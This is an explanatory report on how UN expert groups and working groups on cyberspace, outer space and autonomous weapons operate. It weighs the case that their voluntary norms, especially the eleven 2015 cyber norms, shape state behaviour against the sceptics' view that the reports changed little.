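# The Track Record of UN Expert Groups in Producing Norms That States Follow

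## What UN expert groups are and what they have produced

A group of governmental experts, or GGE, is a small committee of officials that the United Nations convenes to study a contested question of international security and agree on a report about it. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, usually requests the group. The Secretary-General then picks the states, usually 15 to 25, that will each send one expert. The group cannot make law, but it can describe a threat, recommend how governments should behave and propose further talks, though only if no member objects.

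Since 2004, governments have used UN expert groups, and larger bodies modelled on them, to address conduct in cyberspace, the security of satellites and autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human action. Diplomats and scholars disagree about whether this work has changed how states behave. Much of the dispute concerns procedural rules on who may take part, what members may discuss and what it takes to block a text.

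### From a mandate to a report

Every group begins with a mandate, the decision that creates it and sets what it may do. The most recent space group is a typical example. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the General Assembly decided on 30 December 2022, in resolution 77/250, to convene experts from up to 25 states to recommend "substantial elements of an international legally binding instrument" against an arms race in outer space. The Assembly scheduled two weeks of meetings in Geneva in 2023, two more in 2024, and a two-day meeting in New York where every member state could comment. It told the group to work by consensus and said the work would not prejudice any government's position in later negotiations.

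Much depends on what a mandate tells a group to do. In 2003 the Assembly asked the first cyber group only to help the Secretary-General study threats and "possible cooperative measures to address them", according to that group's report. The 2023 space group had to go further and list what a treaty might contain, though it had no authority to negotiate one. The autonomous weapons group instead gets its mandate from the meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that has 128 parties and restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2024 that group's task has been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This wording leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration.

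The Assembly can approve a group's mandate by majority vote even when the group must work by consensus. In December 2021 it voted 150 to 8, with 7 abstentions, to create a working group on threats to satellites (UN General Assembly, *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours*, 2021, voting record). The eight opponents could still take part in the group, and any one of them could block its report.

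For a GGE, UNODA next invites governments to express interest. One UNODA list of current groups shows that governments could do so for an ammunition group until 1 July 2019. The Secretary-General chooses among them, taking regional balance into account, and the chosen governments name their experts. Most of these experts are diplomats. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on further practical measures* (2019) lists the 25 members of the 2018–2019 space group by name and post, and twenty of them worked for a foreign ministry or a diplomatic mission. The other five were law professors sent by Italy and Japan, space agency staff sent by Canada and Romania, and a defence ministry official sent by Kazakhstan.

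Sources differ on whether these experts speak for themselves or for their governments. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament NGO, describes the members of the 2019–2021 cyber group as working in a personal capacity on its page *Group of Governmental Experts on advancing responsible state behaviour in cyberspace*. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two UNODA officials, write in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that the groups formally advise the Secretary-General but in practice have increasingly become places where governments negotiate. The 2018–2019 membership list fits the second account better, because Chile, France and Iran each had different experts at the first and second sessions, which makes sense if the seat belongs to the state.

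The group elects a chair at its first session, usually someone designated beforehand. Chairs come from a small pool. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil chaired the 2018–2019 space group and then the 2019–2021 cyber group. Bassem Hassan, Egypt's expert in Patriota's space group, chaired the next space group. UNODA staff act as secretariat, and researchers from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) serve as consultants.

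The chair of an expert group drafts its text. Patriota, who chaired the 2018–2019 space group, describes the process in an account that the United Nations published with the group's report. After the first session, he sent the experts a grid of possible treaty elements to fill in. He used their entries and the earlier discussion to prepare a first draft, which the group was meant to finish at its second session in March 2019. The members worked through several drafts there but could not agree on any of them.

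If no expert objects, the chair sends the agreed text to the Secretary-General, who passes it to the Assembly with a foreword. Otherwise, the Assembly normally receives a procedural report listing the group's dates, members and topics, with a statement that it reached no consensus. The 2018–2019 space group could submit only a procedural report in its own name, accompanied by a summary for which Patriota alone was responsible.

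The UN General Assembly's response to expert group reports varies. In December 2015 it unanimously called on all member states to be guided by that year's cyber report, according to UNODA's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019). In 2024 it used milder language, "welcoming" the latest space group's adoption of a report by consensus. The CCW parties fill this role for the autonomous weapons group, and they endorsed its guiding principles in 2019.

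### What consensus means

Consensus requires less than unanimity. A text passes if no government formally objects, even if some dislike it and say so. Ebo and Prizeman describe this as ordinary practice in disarmament talks, where delegations record their reservations in an explanation of position. Some go further and "dissociate" themselves from particular passages. When the UN's cyber working group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they referred to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's list of development targets. It did not object to adoption, so the report stands as a consensus document.

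GGEs have no written rules of procedure. They work by consensus as a matter of established practice, so every member must accept every substantive recommendation. Ebo and Prizeman note that a single expert has sometimes prevented agreement on a substantive report.

Governments that lose a text this way have one other route, a vote in the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that could adopt it only by consensus. Some delegations argued that support was so overwhelming that it amounted to consensus, but the conference president ruled that it did not. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. Wording adopted by vote carries less weight afterwards. Diplomats reuse consensus text in later documents as "agreed language" without arguing over it again, and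 Ebo and Prizeman observe that they are less likely to do this with text that passed by vote.

### Closed groups, open groups and the CCW group

GGEs are closed, which keeps the number of negotiators low. Cyber GGEs grew from 15 members to 20 and then 25, and they generally met for four sessions, split between New York and Geneva. Other states can comment but have no say in the decision. The mandate for the 2019–2021 round required the chair to consult regional organisations and hold informal meetings open to all member states.

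An open-ended working group (OEWG) is open to any member state and also decides by consensus. "Open-ended" refers to membership; these groups do have end dates. They produce far more discussion. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) draws on 3,210 statements by states across the eleven sessions of the 2021–2025 cyber group. (ICT, or information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for cyber matters.) Outsiders also have slightly more access. In the current space working group, according to UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*, non-governmental organisations with UN consultative status may speak and submit papers as observers. Others may attend if the member states do not object.

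The open format came to cyberspace in 2018, when the United States proposed another GGE, Russia made a rival proposal for an OEWG, and the Assembly approved both. The two groups ran at the same time and covered overlapping subjects. Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), Estonia's expert in the closed group, recalls in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* that Western democracies suspected Russia's motives, while many other states liked the prospect of taking part.

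The autonomous weapons group is called a GGE, but its composition resembles that of an OEWG. All CCW parties are members, and UNODA lists other states, international organisations, civil society and academia among those who may attend. Unlike an OEWG, the group answers to the treaty's parties, who must keep renewing its mandate and who decide by consensus. One party can therefore hold up the group's creation or renewal as well as its report, whereas no single state can stop the Assembly from creating or renewing a group by vote.

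### The groups on the three subjects

Numbers such as 58/32 refer to General Assembly resolutions or decisions. Symbols beginning with A/ or CCW/ identify reports in the UN's document system.

| Subject and format | Dates | Members | Mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace: GGE | 2004–2005 | 15 | Study threats and possible cooperative measures (58/32) | No consensus (A/60/202) |
| Cyberspace: GGE | 2009–2010 | 15 | Continue the study (60/45) | Consensus report (A/65/201) |
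| Cyberspace: GGE | 2012–2013 | 15 | Continue the study (66/24) | Consensus report (A/68/98) |
| Cyberspace: GGE | 2014–2015 | 20 | Continue the study, including how international law applies (68/243) | Consensus report (A/70/174) |
| Cyberspace: GGE | 2016–2017 | 25 | Continue the study, including norms and law (70/237) | No consensus (A/72/327) |
| Cyberspace: GGE | 2019–2021 | 25 | Promote common understandings and implementation (73/266) | Consensus report (A/76/135) |
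| Cyberspace: OEWG | 2019–2021 | All member states | Develop the norms further (73/27) | Consensus report (A/75/816) |
| Cyberspace: OEWG | 2021–2025 | All member states | Common understandings on threats, norms and law; confidence-building (75/240) | Three annual reports and a final report, all by consensus (A/80/257) |
| Cyberspace: Global Mechanism | From 2026 | All member states | Permanent forum on the same subjects (80/16) | In progress |
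| Space: GGE | 2012–2013 | 15 | Study transparency and confidence-building measures (65/68) | Consensus report (A/68/189) |
| Space: GGE | 2018–2019 | 25 | Recommend elements of a binding instrument (72/250) | No consensus (A/74/77) |
| Space: OEWG | 2022–2023 | All member states | Recommend norms of responsible behaviour (76/231) | No report; chair's summary only |
| Space: GGE | 2023–2024 | 24 | Recommend elements of a binding instrument (77/250) | Consensus report (A/79/364) |
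| Space: OEWG | 2025–2028 | All member states | Recommendations on preventing an arms race in all its aspects (79/512) | In progress |
| Autonomous weapons: informal meetings of experts | 2014–2016 | Open to all CCW parties | Discuss questions the technology raises (2013 meeting of CCW parties) | Yearly reports to the parties |
| Autonomous weapons: GGE | 2017–2023 | All CCW parties | Examine the technology and, later, the rules that might govern it | Ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019; no agreed conclusions for 2020 or 2021; agreed reports in 2022 and 2023 |
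| Autonomous weapons: same GGE, new mandate | From 2024 | All CCW parties | Formulate elements of an instrument | Successive versions of a "rolling text" |

The members of the 2022–2023 space working group could not agree even on a procedural account of their meetings, an outcome that Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* calls unprecedented. The remaining record is the United Nations' *Chairperson's Summary* (2023), which the chair issued on personal authority. Raju's *Developments in space security governance* reports that Britain and Russia each proposed a successor later that year. The Assembly approved two parallel working groups, then replaced them with a single one, which has met in Geneva since April 2025.

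UN and outside records differ slightly on why the expert group on autonomous weapons produced no report for 2020. UNODA attributes this to the pandemic. Digital Watch, which follows digital policy talks, reports that the group had been unable to develop and agree on a report, citing the chair's summary issued in April 2021.

The Global Mechanism, unlike everything above it in the table, has no end date. Governments agreed on its design in the 2021–2025 cyber working group, and the Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16. UNODA's calendar for the mechanism's first year lists an organisational session in March 2026, a plenary in July, and thematic group meetings on 7–11 December.

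### Why governments use such groups

One reason for creating an expert group is that no existing UN body clearly covers a new subject. Russia first brought information security to the General Assembly in 1998. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, governments settled on an expert group under the Assembly's committee for disarmament and security after several attempts to open the discussion in other UN venues. The Assembly has since regularly used groups of governmental experts (GGEs) for emerging security topics.

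The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties, is also deadlocked. It decides by consensus and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman think this is partly why bodies set up to give advice have become places to negotiate. Space is the clearest example, because preventing an arms race there has been on the Conference's agenda since 1982.

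Setting up a group also commits states to little. A group sits for a few weeks, its members negotiate under a clause that protects their governments' later positions, and what it produces is not binding. A foreign ministry can try out an idea, or learn how far a rival will go, at little risk. Governments with a fixed aim care about the mandate, because a group told to list treaty elements will discuss different questions from one told to recommend voluntary behaviour. The competing resolutions on cyberspace in 2018 and on space in 2023 were partly contests over the mandate.

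Some participants also value the meetings themselves. Vasiliev, the Russian ambassador who chaired the 2012–2013 space group, reported in a 2015 talk, *TCBMs* (transparency and confidence-building measures), the group's conclusion that it had itself helped build confidence. Tiirmaa-Klaar similarly thinks the short report of the 2009–2010 cyber group mattered less than the relationships officials formed while drafting it.

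### Norms, treaty rules and confidence-building measures

Most of these groups' recommendations are norms, meaning voluntary, shared expectations about how states should behave. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021), the report of the last cyber GGE, says that norms set standards for responsible behaviour and express what the international community expects, but do not seek to limit or prohibit action "otherwise consistent with international law". A state that accepts such a norm therefore gives up no legal right.

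Unlike an expert group's recommendation, a treaty rule binds every state that has joined the treaty, and other states can hold a state that breaks it legally responsible. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and a party that did so would be in breach whatever its reasons. The 2012–2013 space group, by contrast, recommended that states give notice of scheduled satellite manoeuvres. If a government gives no notice, other governments can complain, but they have no legal claim under the recommendation. Endorsement by the General Assembly does not change this, because Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations too.

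The groups' reports mix binding obligations with voluntary norms. The 2012–2013 cyber group affirmed that the UN Charter, which is binding law, applies to states' use of computers. The 2014–2015 group restated such obligations and set out eleven voluntary norms in the same report. Readers have to check each sentence to see whether it repeats an existing obligation or adds an expectation that states may decline.

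Voluntary measures can become binding. Members of the 2023–2024 space group pointed out, in the United Nations' *Report by the Chair of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), that governments can write them into national law and that they can also contribute to later treaties. In the CCW, a binding measure would be a new protocol, like the existing one that bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind.

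Confidence-building measures have the narrower purpose of lowering the risk that one state misreads another's intentions. Examples include announcing a rocket launch beforehand, inviting foreign officials to visit a launch site, and naming an office that another government can call during a cyber incident. Unlike norms, which concern what a state should or should not do to others, these measures mostly concern what it tells them. They can be voluntary or part of a treaty; Vasiliev counted five existing space treaties that contain some. They also fall short of verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping its word. In the 2023–2024 space group, some experts stressed that a treaty might include confidence-building measures alongside verification but could not substitute them for it.

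## The case that expert groups set standards states now use

People who think the expert groups have succeeded usually point to cyberspace, and above all to the eleven norms of the 2014–2015 group. Those norms ask states, among other things, not to damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law and not to knowingly let others launch wrongful attacks from their territory. Attacks have continued. Ransomware gangs with roots in Russia have grown richer, and China is accused of preparing to disrupt civilian water supplies. In early 2024 Liesyl Franz, a deputy assistant secretary in the US State Department's cyber bureau, argued in The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official* that the norms describe the behaviour governments can expect of one another and were not meant to work as a UN enforcement mechanism. When a state departs from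 that behaviour, she said, "we can use that as a foundation to call it out".

Her answer is the last step of a longer argument, parts of which UN researchers, European diplomats and veterans of the talks also make. Before the reports, governments had no agreed expectations about one another's conduct in cyberspace. The expert groups set out such expectations, every UN member later accepted them, and states have since built institutions around them. Finally, a norm that has been broken survives as long as other states treat the breach as a violation.

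### Before the reports

The historical claim is the easiest to support. In 2010 the second cyber group noted a "lack of shared understanding" about norms for states' use of computers and recommended more dialogue, according to Kastelic (2026) in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, written for UNIDIR. Within five years governments had the eleven norms, which Kastelic counts among the most notable achievements of the group that wrote them. Healey and Maurer (2016) recalled in *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* that only a few years earlier governments worldwide had accepted almost no norms on cyber conflict. Even the United States, which had long promoted such norms, had publicly announced very few.

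Finnemore and Hollis (2016) point out in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* that national regulations, treaties, professional standards and technical protocols already governed much of what happened online. Governments lacked a more specific expectation, addressed to all of them, about what they were allowed to do to each other.

The experts also don't deserve all the credit for 2015. That September, the United States and China agreed not to hack companies for commercial advantage, and in November the G20 group of large economies took the same position. Finnemore and Hollis used this as their example of a cyber norm that might be spreading quickly.

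### How twenty governments' text became everyone's

Finnemore's *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017) points out that nobody can create a norm by announcing it, because a norm exists only when the relevant group believes in it and accepts that it applies to its members. Twenty governments wrote the 2015 text, so the favourable view of expert groups depends on how the other 173 responded to it.

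States accepted the norms in stages. After the General Assembly's unanimous call in 2015, a working group open to every member reaffirmed the norms by consensus in March 2021. During the next working group, most of the states that spoke repeated their support. Kastelic finds no state on record as explicitly opposing the norms, though some came close. Cuba and Iran questioned the legitimacy of a list that so few countries had drawn up, while Russia and Nicaragua doubted that voluntary norms could keep the peace.

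Finnemore argues that acceptance at the UN matters because governments care about their standing in groups they identify with. Many states, especially Western ones, feel more pressure to follow the UN group's norms than those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia. States may follow norms they dislike, which she compares to wearing a necktie: most people would not choose to wear one, but they put one on when the occasion demands it.

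Diplomats describe something similar in more practical terms. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, explains in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* (2025) that UN diplomacy builds up a system of references. The more often resolutions repeat a term, the more relevant it becomes, until it represents what states have collectively agreed. This is the "agreed language" that Ebo and Prizeman describe. Hurel gives the example of ransomware, which crippled government ministries in Costa Rica in 2022. The next year, states included ransomware in the working group's annual report, and it is now officially a matter of international peace and security.

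The standard theory of how such acceptance spreads comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). "Norm entrepreneurs", who can be people or governments, persuade a first set of states to adopt a norm. Once enough states have adopted it, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades" to the remaining states, which follow largely by imitation because their leaders feel pressure to conform and want legitimacy and esteem. Eventually everyone takes the norm for granted and stops debating it.

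Votes for women spread this way. Campaigners took more than eighty years, until 1930, to win over twenty states, and then about forty-eight more followed within two decades. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Some states also matter more because a norm fails without their support. A ban on landmines, for example, would fail if no country that made mines supported it.

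The cyber norms are probably nearer the beginning of the process than that measure suggests, even though every UN member has accepted them and the United States, Russia and China all took part in the negotiations. A government that adopted women's suffrage changed who could vote, whereas a government that let a consensus report pass in New York changed nothing at home that day. What states did after accepting the norms is therefore more important.

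### What states have built

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that in most cases a norm must become part of specific rules and organisations before it can spread widely. These institutions define what counts as a violation and help states coordinate disapproval and punishment. After the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped governments organise near-universal sanctions on Iraq and an invasive inspection system.

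Supporters of the cyber norms can point to substantial work on clarifying them. The 2019–2021 expert group wrote guidance on carrying out each of the eleven norms, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) produced its own checklist. A voluntary national survey helps governments find gaps, and South Korea and Ghana told the working group that it had helped them make domestic policy. Even Russia, which wants a binding treaty, submitted a review of how its national laws comply with the norms.

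The working group also set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. The Global Mechanism takes over the directory along with the norms. In *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, EU Cyber Direct (2026) considers it an achievement that states agreed on a permanent body when multilateral processes have more often fractured. It expects the body's regular meetings and its reviews every five years to provide fixed occasions for asking governments what they have done.

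The European Union has also committed €140 million to projects that strengthen other countries' cyber defences while promoting the international rules, according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. In July its diplomats presented a paper with examples of how the EU itself applies the norms. Finnemore and Hollis describe such funding and training as a standard way to spread a norm, because officials trained by a norm's promoters tend to pick up the norm as well. Some of the norms call for states to help one another, and Franz argues that American aid to the victims of an attack also signals what responsible behaviour looks like.

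Many delegates, like Vasiliev and Tiirmaa-Klaar before them, also valued the talks in themselves. Eugene Tan writes in RUSI's collection that the sentence delegates said most often in the 2021–2025 working group was probably "The OEWG is a confidence building measure". He finds this paradoxical because confidence among states was extremely low at the time.

States have built very little to coordinate disapproval. They have no agreed procedure for deciding who carried out an attack. Cuba, China and Pakistan called for an impartial international body to decide this, while other governments insisted that attribution is a sovereign decision. The working group's final report omits the discussion. Each government therefore decides alone whether a breach has happened and whether to say so.

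### Why a broken norm can survive

Murders happen in every country despite laws against them. People still regard those laws as real because everyone involved, including the killer, behaves as though the killing broke a rule. The police investigate, the neighbours are appalled, and the killer hides the body or pleads self-defence.

Finnemore and Sikkink apply the same reasoning to states. They write that we recognise a breach because it produces disapproval or stigma, and that states' excuses and justifications give researchers evidence of a norm. In the 1990s the United States went to some trouble to explain why it kept landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately avoid defining a norm by whether states obey it, because that would prevent them from finding out whether norms affect behaviour.

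Reactions also matter because repeated behavior becomes a norm when nobody challenges it. Finnemore and Hollis give the example of a week of meetings in which people sit more or less at random on the first day, return to the same chairs on the second, and by Friday all know which seat is Jane's. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. Finnemore and Hollis think it did so to keep other governments from coming to regard commercial espionage as normal, as they might have if Washington had said nothing.

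A norm can influence a state that accepts it insincerely. The Soviet Union did not mean the human rights commitments it made in the Helsinki Accords of 1975, but its formal adherence gave critics a platform, and Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, grew out of it. Scholars call the general effect "entrapment". A government's past statements make some of its later conduct awkward, and it may change that conduct to avoid charges of hypocrisy.

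Governments do sometimes treat cyber operations in this way. After hackers exploited Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, the United States and its allies accused China of "irresponsible state behavior". The EU named no state sponsor, but its declaration described the campaign as "in contradiction with the norms of responsible state behaviour" and noted that all UN members had endorsed them. France and Czechia have cited the norms in accusations of their own. (How often governments do this, and whether it has any effect, is a matter for later sections.)

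States accused of breaking the norms sometimes respond in ways that imply they accept them. In February 2025 the American delegate told the UN working group that China was positioning itself in critical infrastructure networks around the world to do harm. China's delegate asked whether the United States would promise that it had never done the same. In the exchange as Hurel quotes it, neither side claimed a right to do such things, and a charge of hypocrisy makes little sense without a standard that both sides are supposed to meet. A Chinese official's claim that American hacking violated international law is a weaker example. Franz took it as at least a recognition of the norms, but the official invoked law in general, and China never published the evidence it had promised.

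Two of the theorists behind this view, Finnemore and Hollis, have since complicated it. By 2020 accusations were multiplying, but their article *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) observed that accused states uniformly denied them or declined to comment, and did not change their behaviour. According to a Jotwell review by the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, Finnemore and Hollis argue that shaming works where a norm already exists. A government accused of torture disputes the facts or how the rule applies to them, but not the rule itself. In cyberspace the rules are less clear and less entrenched, and blocs of countries disagree about them.

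Finnemore and Hollis propose that an accusation is often an "opening bid", in which the accuser suggests that conduct of this sort should be off limits. Other governments may accept, partly accept, or reject the suggestion. If such accusations persist and spread, a norm may form, and perhaps eventually customary international law, which arises from what states do in the belief that law requires it.

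This helps the case for the expert groups by explaining how an accusation can matter even if the culprit neither confesses nor stops. But it also weakens the case, because if governments are still bidding over the rules, the experts did not settle them in 2015, and some of the credit for any norm that emerges belongs to the accusers. Supporters can reply that a shared text helps the bidding. Hurel makes roughly this point when she calls the UN framework a "vital common language" for stating and enforcing expectations.

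### When violations would refute a norm

The norm against murder could also die, even with the law still in place, if the police stopped investigating and killers openly claimed to have acted within their rights. Norms between states have changed this much before. Finnemore recalls that the victor in a war could once expect to keep the spoils. During the twentieth century states stopped recognising claims to territory taken by force, and she thought that events in Crimea might have unsettled even that norm.

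The cyber norms would be in similar trouble if states openly defended attacks on hospitals or power grids as legitimate, or if other governments stopped objecting to them. They would also be in trouble, though less visibly, if governments objected only to attacks by rivals. "Irresponsible" would then mean little more than "hostile", with no shared expectation behind it.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether norms influence cyber operations than whether the law influences murderers. A killer's denial is evidence that he fears the law. A state that denies a cyber operation may fear disapproval, but it may also want to protect its methods or avoid retaliation. Finnemore and Hollis read American silence about Stuxnet, the attack on Iranian centrifuges that press reports attribute to the United States, as partly a wish not to set a precedent. If so, a norm, or at least concern about one, influenced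 Washington's silence. But Washington would have been just as silent if it had only wanted to protect its tools.

A norm can also survive every breach and still restrain nobody. We believe murder laws save lives because we have reason to think more people would kill without them, not because killers are ashamed. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory counters the objection that states break the cyber norms, but it does not show that states would behave worse without them. Franz said cautiously that joint accusations "seem to have had at least some effect" and did not immediately say what it was.

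### What has to be true of state conduct

The modest version of the favourable view is that the reports gave states a common basis for judging one another. If so, governments outside the Western alliances must also use the norms, and some government must occasionally apply them to a friendly state. Accused states must deny the charge, excuse their conduct or make a counter-accusation, rather than claim they were entitled to act. Some of the laws, offices and procedures that governments list as implementation must exist because of the norms, rather than being older policies relabelled.

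The ambitious version of the claim is that the norms make cyberspace safer. For that to be true, all of this must hold, and at least a few governments must also have given up operations that they could have carried out and, without the norms, would have wanted to. Outsiders will rarely see this directly, and scholars disagree about what evidence could substitute for it.

The same conditions apply to space and autonomous weapons. If the 2012–2013 space group set a standard, states should be giving notice of satellite manoeuvres because of it and complaining when others do not. If the guiding principles on autonomous weapons are a standard, governments should be citing them when they decide what to build and buy, and sometimes rejecting a weapon because of them.

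## The case that the reports changed little

Eneken Tikk advised Estonia's expert in three successive cyber groups, and Mika Kerttunen advised Finland's in the last of them, which broke up in 2017 without a report. They thought the eleven norms were good practical advice, but *Parabasis* (Tikk and Kerttunen, 2018) describes them as "not new, nor are they norms", only recommendations that governments would first have to accept.

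Other sceptics include a former ambassador, international lawyers and think-tank analysts. They disagree about a good deal, but most broadly argue that a group working by consensus drops whatever its members most dispute, leaving mostly law or good practice that governments already accepted. They also argue that nobody checks whether governments comply, and that those able to do what the norms forbid go on doing it.

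### What consensus leaves out

James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that if the major problems in cybersecurity are crime, espionage and warfare, the UN groups did not address them. Cybercrime went to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and states have since agreed a binding convention on it. Negotiators routinely leave out espionage. They discussed offensive operations only in general terms and set aside privacy and data protection as matters outside international security. Lewis thinks these omissions made agreement possible, because no major power will renounce offensive cyber operations.

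The dispute over the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, shows how a disputed subject can drop out of a report. In 2015 Russia and China objected to naming this law in the report, arguing that naming it would legitimise war in cyberspace. The experts settled for a reference to "the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction". These principles come from the law of armed conflict, but the experts did not say so, and they kept the phrase out of the list of norms. According to Lewis, some Western governments were not unhappy with the impasse, which preserved their own freedom of action.

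The next group was instructed to study how international law applies, but could not agree. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, identifies three additions that blocked the text: the right to respond to another state's wrongful acts, the right to self-defence, and humanitarian law. *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (Henriksen, 2019) quotes the Cuban expert's objection that the draft would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations" in which the powerful always prevailed. The American expert, Michele Markoff, complained that the text "falls short of our mandate", the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

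Schmitt and Vihul believed that no international lawyer could deny that these rules apply, so they attributed the refusal to deliberate politicisation. Tikk and Kerttunen are more sympathetic to the states that refused. China read the UN Charter's ban on force as absolute in cyberspace and saw a clause on self-defence as permission to fight there. The governments pressing hardest for the clause, including the United States and Britain, also had cyber operations to protect.

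Negotiators have since mostly postponed the question of how humanitarian law applies. In March 2021 the open working group moved humanitarian law out of its agreed report and into a summary that the chair issued alone, despite a plea from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Two months later the last expert group recognised a "need for further study" of how and when the law's principles apply. In *Incremental Progress or Circular Motion* (2021), Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador who advises the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, found the same evasiveness on software flaws. He points out that government buyers have driven up the black-market price of undisclosed flaws, yet the experts wrote only that states "could consider" legal frameworks for handling such flaws and curbing the trade.

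### What the agreed text adds

The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure covers only damage that already breaches international law, so read literally it adds no restrictions for a government that obeys that law.

Much of the remaining text concerns housekeeping. Tikk and Kerttunen observe that the groups often dealt with routine transparency, cooperation and coordination, in language borrowed from arms control. The people who would carry out the recommendations work in computer emergency teams and IT ministries, not in foreign or defence ministries. As of 2018, they add, even the states that had sat in the groups had not explicitly taken up the recommendations in their national cyber strategies. (The work that South Korea and Ghana reported to the second working group came later.)

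The list of norms has not grown either. The 2021 expert group repeated the eleven existing norms and added commentary that Meyer found "thin and even threadbare". During the 2021–2025 working group, some governments proposed two more, on access to technology and on countermeasures, but the group adopted neither. A Dutch-funded commission had suggested others, which Lewis considers marginal or redundant.

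This premise is weaker than the first. Restating a rule can matter when some states don't yet accept it, as was the case in cyberspace. Henriksen recalls that before 2013 China had consistently stressed how difficult it was to apply international law to computers. Russia had argued that existing law had virtually no means of regulating information weapons. Both gave ground when they let the 2013 group affirm that the Charter applies. Tikk and Kerttunen think the talks reached their best balance in that report, "settling on little". A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, on the 2017 failure also dates the talks' peak to 2013, while Lewis puts it at 2015.

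### Compliance without inspectors

Lewis calls the lack of accountability the chief problem for cyber norms. Governments have no agreed way to verify compliance, and he thinks an international inspectorate, like the one that monitors nuclear material, would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. The working group's checklist for carrying out the norms sets a low standard, with steps as basic as acknowledging receipt of a message.

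The confidence-building measures have a similar weakness. The officials who drafted the early ones drew on two Cold War agreements, the Helsinki Final Act and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Those agreements relied on tools such as advance notice, numerical ceilings and geographic limits, and it is hard to see how these would apply to cyber operations, which depend on surprise. They also covered the powers most likely to fight each other, whereas the cyber measures are mostly used to share information between countries that were never likely to attack one another.

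Stefan Soesanto and Fosca D'Incau of the European Council on Foreign Relations argued in *The UN GGE is dead* (2017) that rules must be binding, violations must be punished and words must mean something, and that the UN group "failed on all three accounts".

Legal force may matter less than they suppose. Lewis himself cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among states to limit the spread of missiles. The agreement is not legally binding, and its members rely on shared intelligence to monitor compliance, yet he counts very few breaches. He attributes this to a common view of the danger. In cyberspace, according to Tikk and Kerttunen, the 2017 deadlock showed that states did not agree even on whether a threat to international peace exists.

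### Why capable states carry on

Sceptics describe violations as routine. *Getting beyond Norms* (Hathaway, 2017) called disrupting or damaging critical infrastructure "the new normal", and *Global Cyber Security* (Meyer, 2026) says that placing malware in rivals' power grids and water systems is evidently widespread.

Lewis attributes this to the size of the danger. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into decades of arms talks, and no cyber-attack has caused as much fear. In *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*, Mazanec made a similar forecast based on the history of other new weapons. He granted that competition might give the great powers reasons to cooperate, but thought norms constraining them were unlikely to follow.

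The Internet Governance Project (2018), a group of internet policy researchers, doubts that governments mean what they sign, because they give up nothing by accepting general principles. Russia and China sponsored a code of conduct against using information to undermine other countries' political systems, but Russia then ran influence operations in the United States.

Supporters of the groups reply that a broken norm survives as long as other states treat the breach as a violation. Lewis thinks governments have become used to violations, many of which they do not detect at once. Tikk and Kerttunen also doubt that disapproval has much force between states. They reject the comparison with table manners, which resembles Finnemore's necktie example. In their view, social pressure works among people who share an identity, and perhaps within the EU or ASEAN, whose members have already agreed on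 common aims, but they do not see where it would come from among 193 governments that share little beyond a belief in their own sovereignty. The joint accusations over Microsoft Exchange fit this account because most of the governments that made them were already allies.

### Whether a report can do harm

At the end of 2018, Tikk argued in ICT4Peace's *The year that cyber peace became non-binding* that promoting voluntary norms was worse than useless because it lowered the status of law that already bound states. The G7, the G20, ASEAN and others had followed the UN experts in promoting norms, all of them voluntary, while several of the governments involved were running cyber operations.

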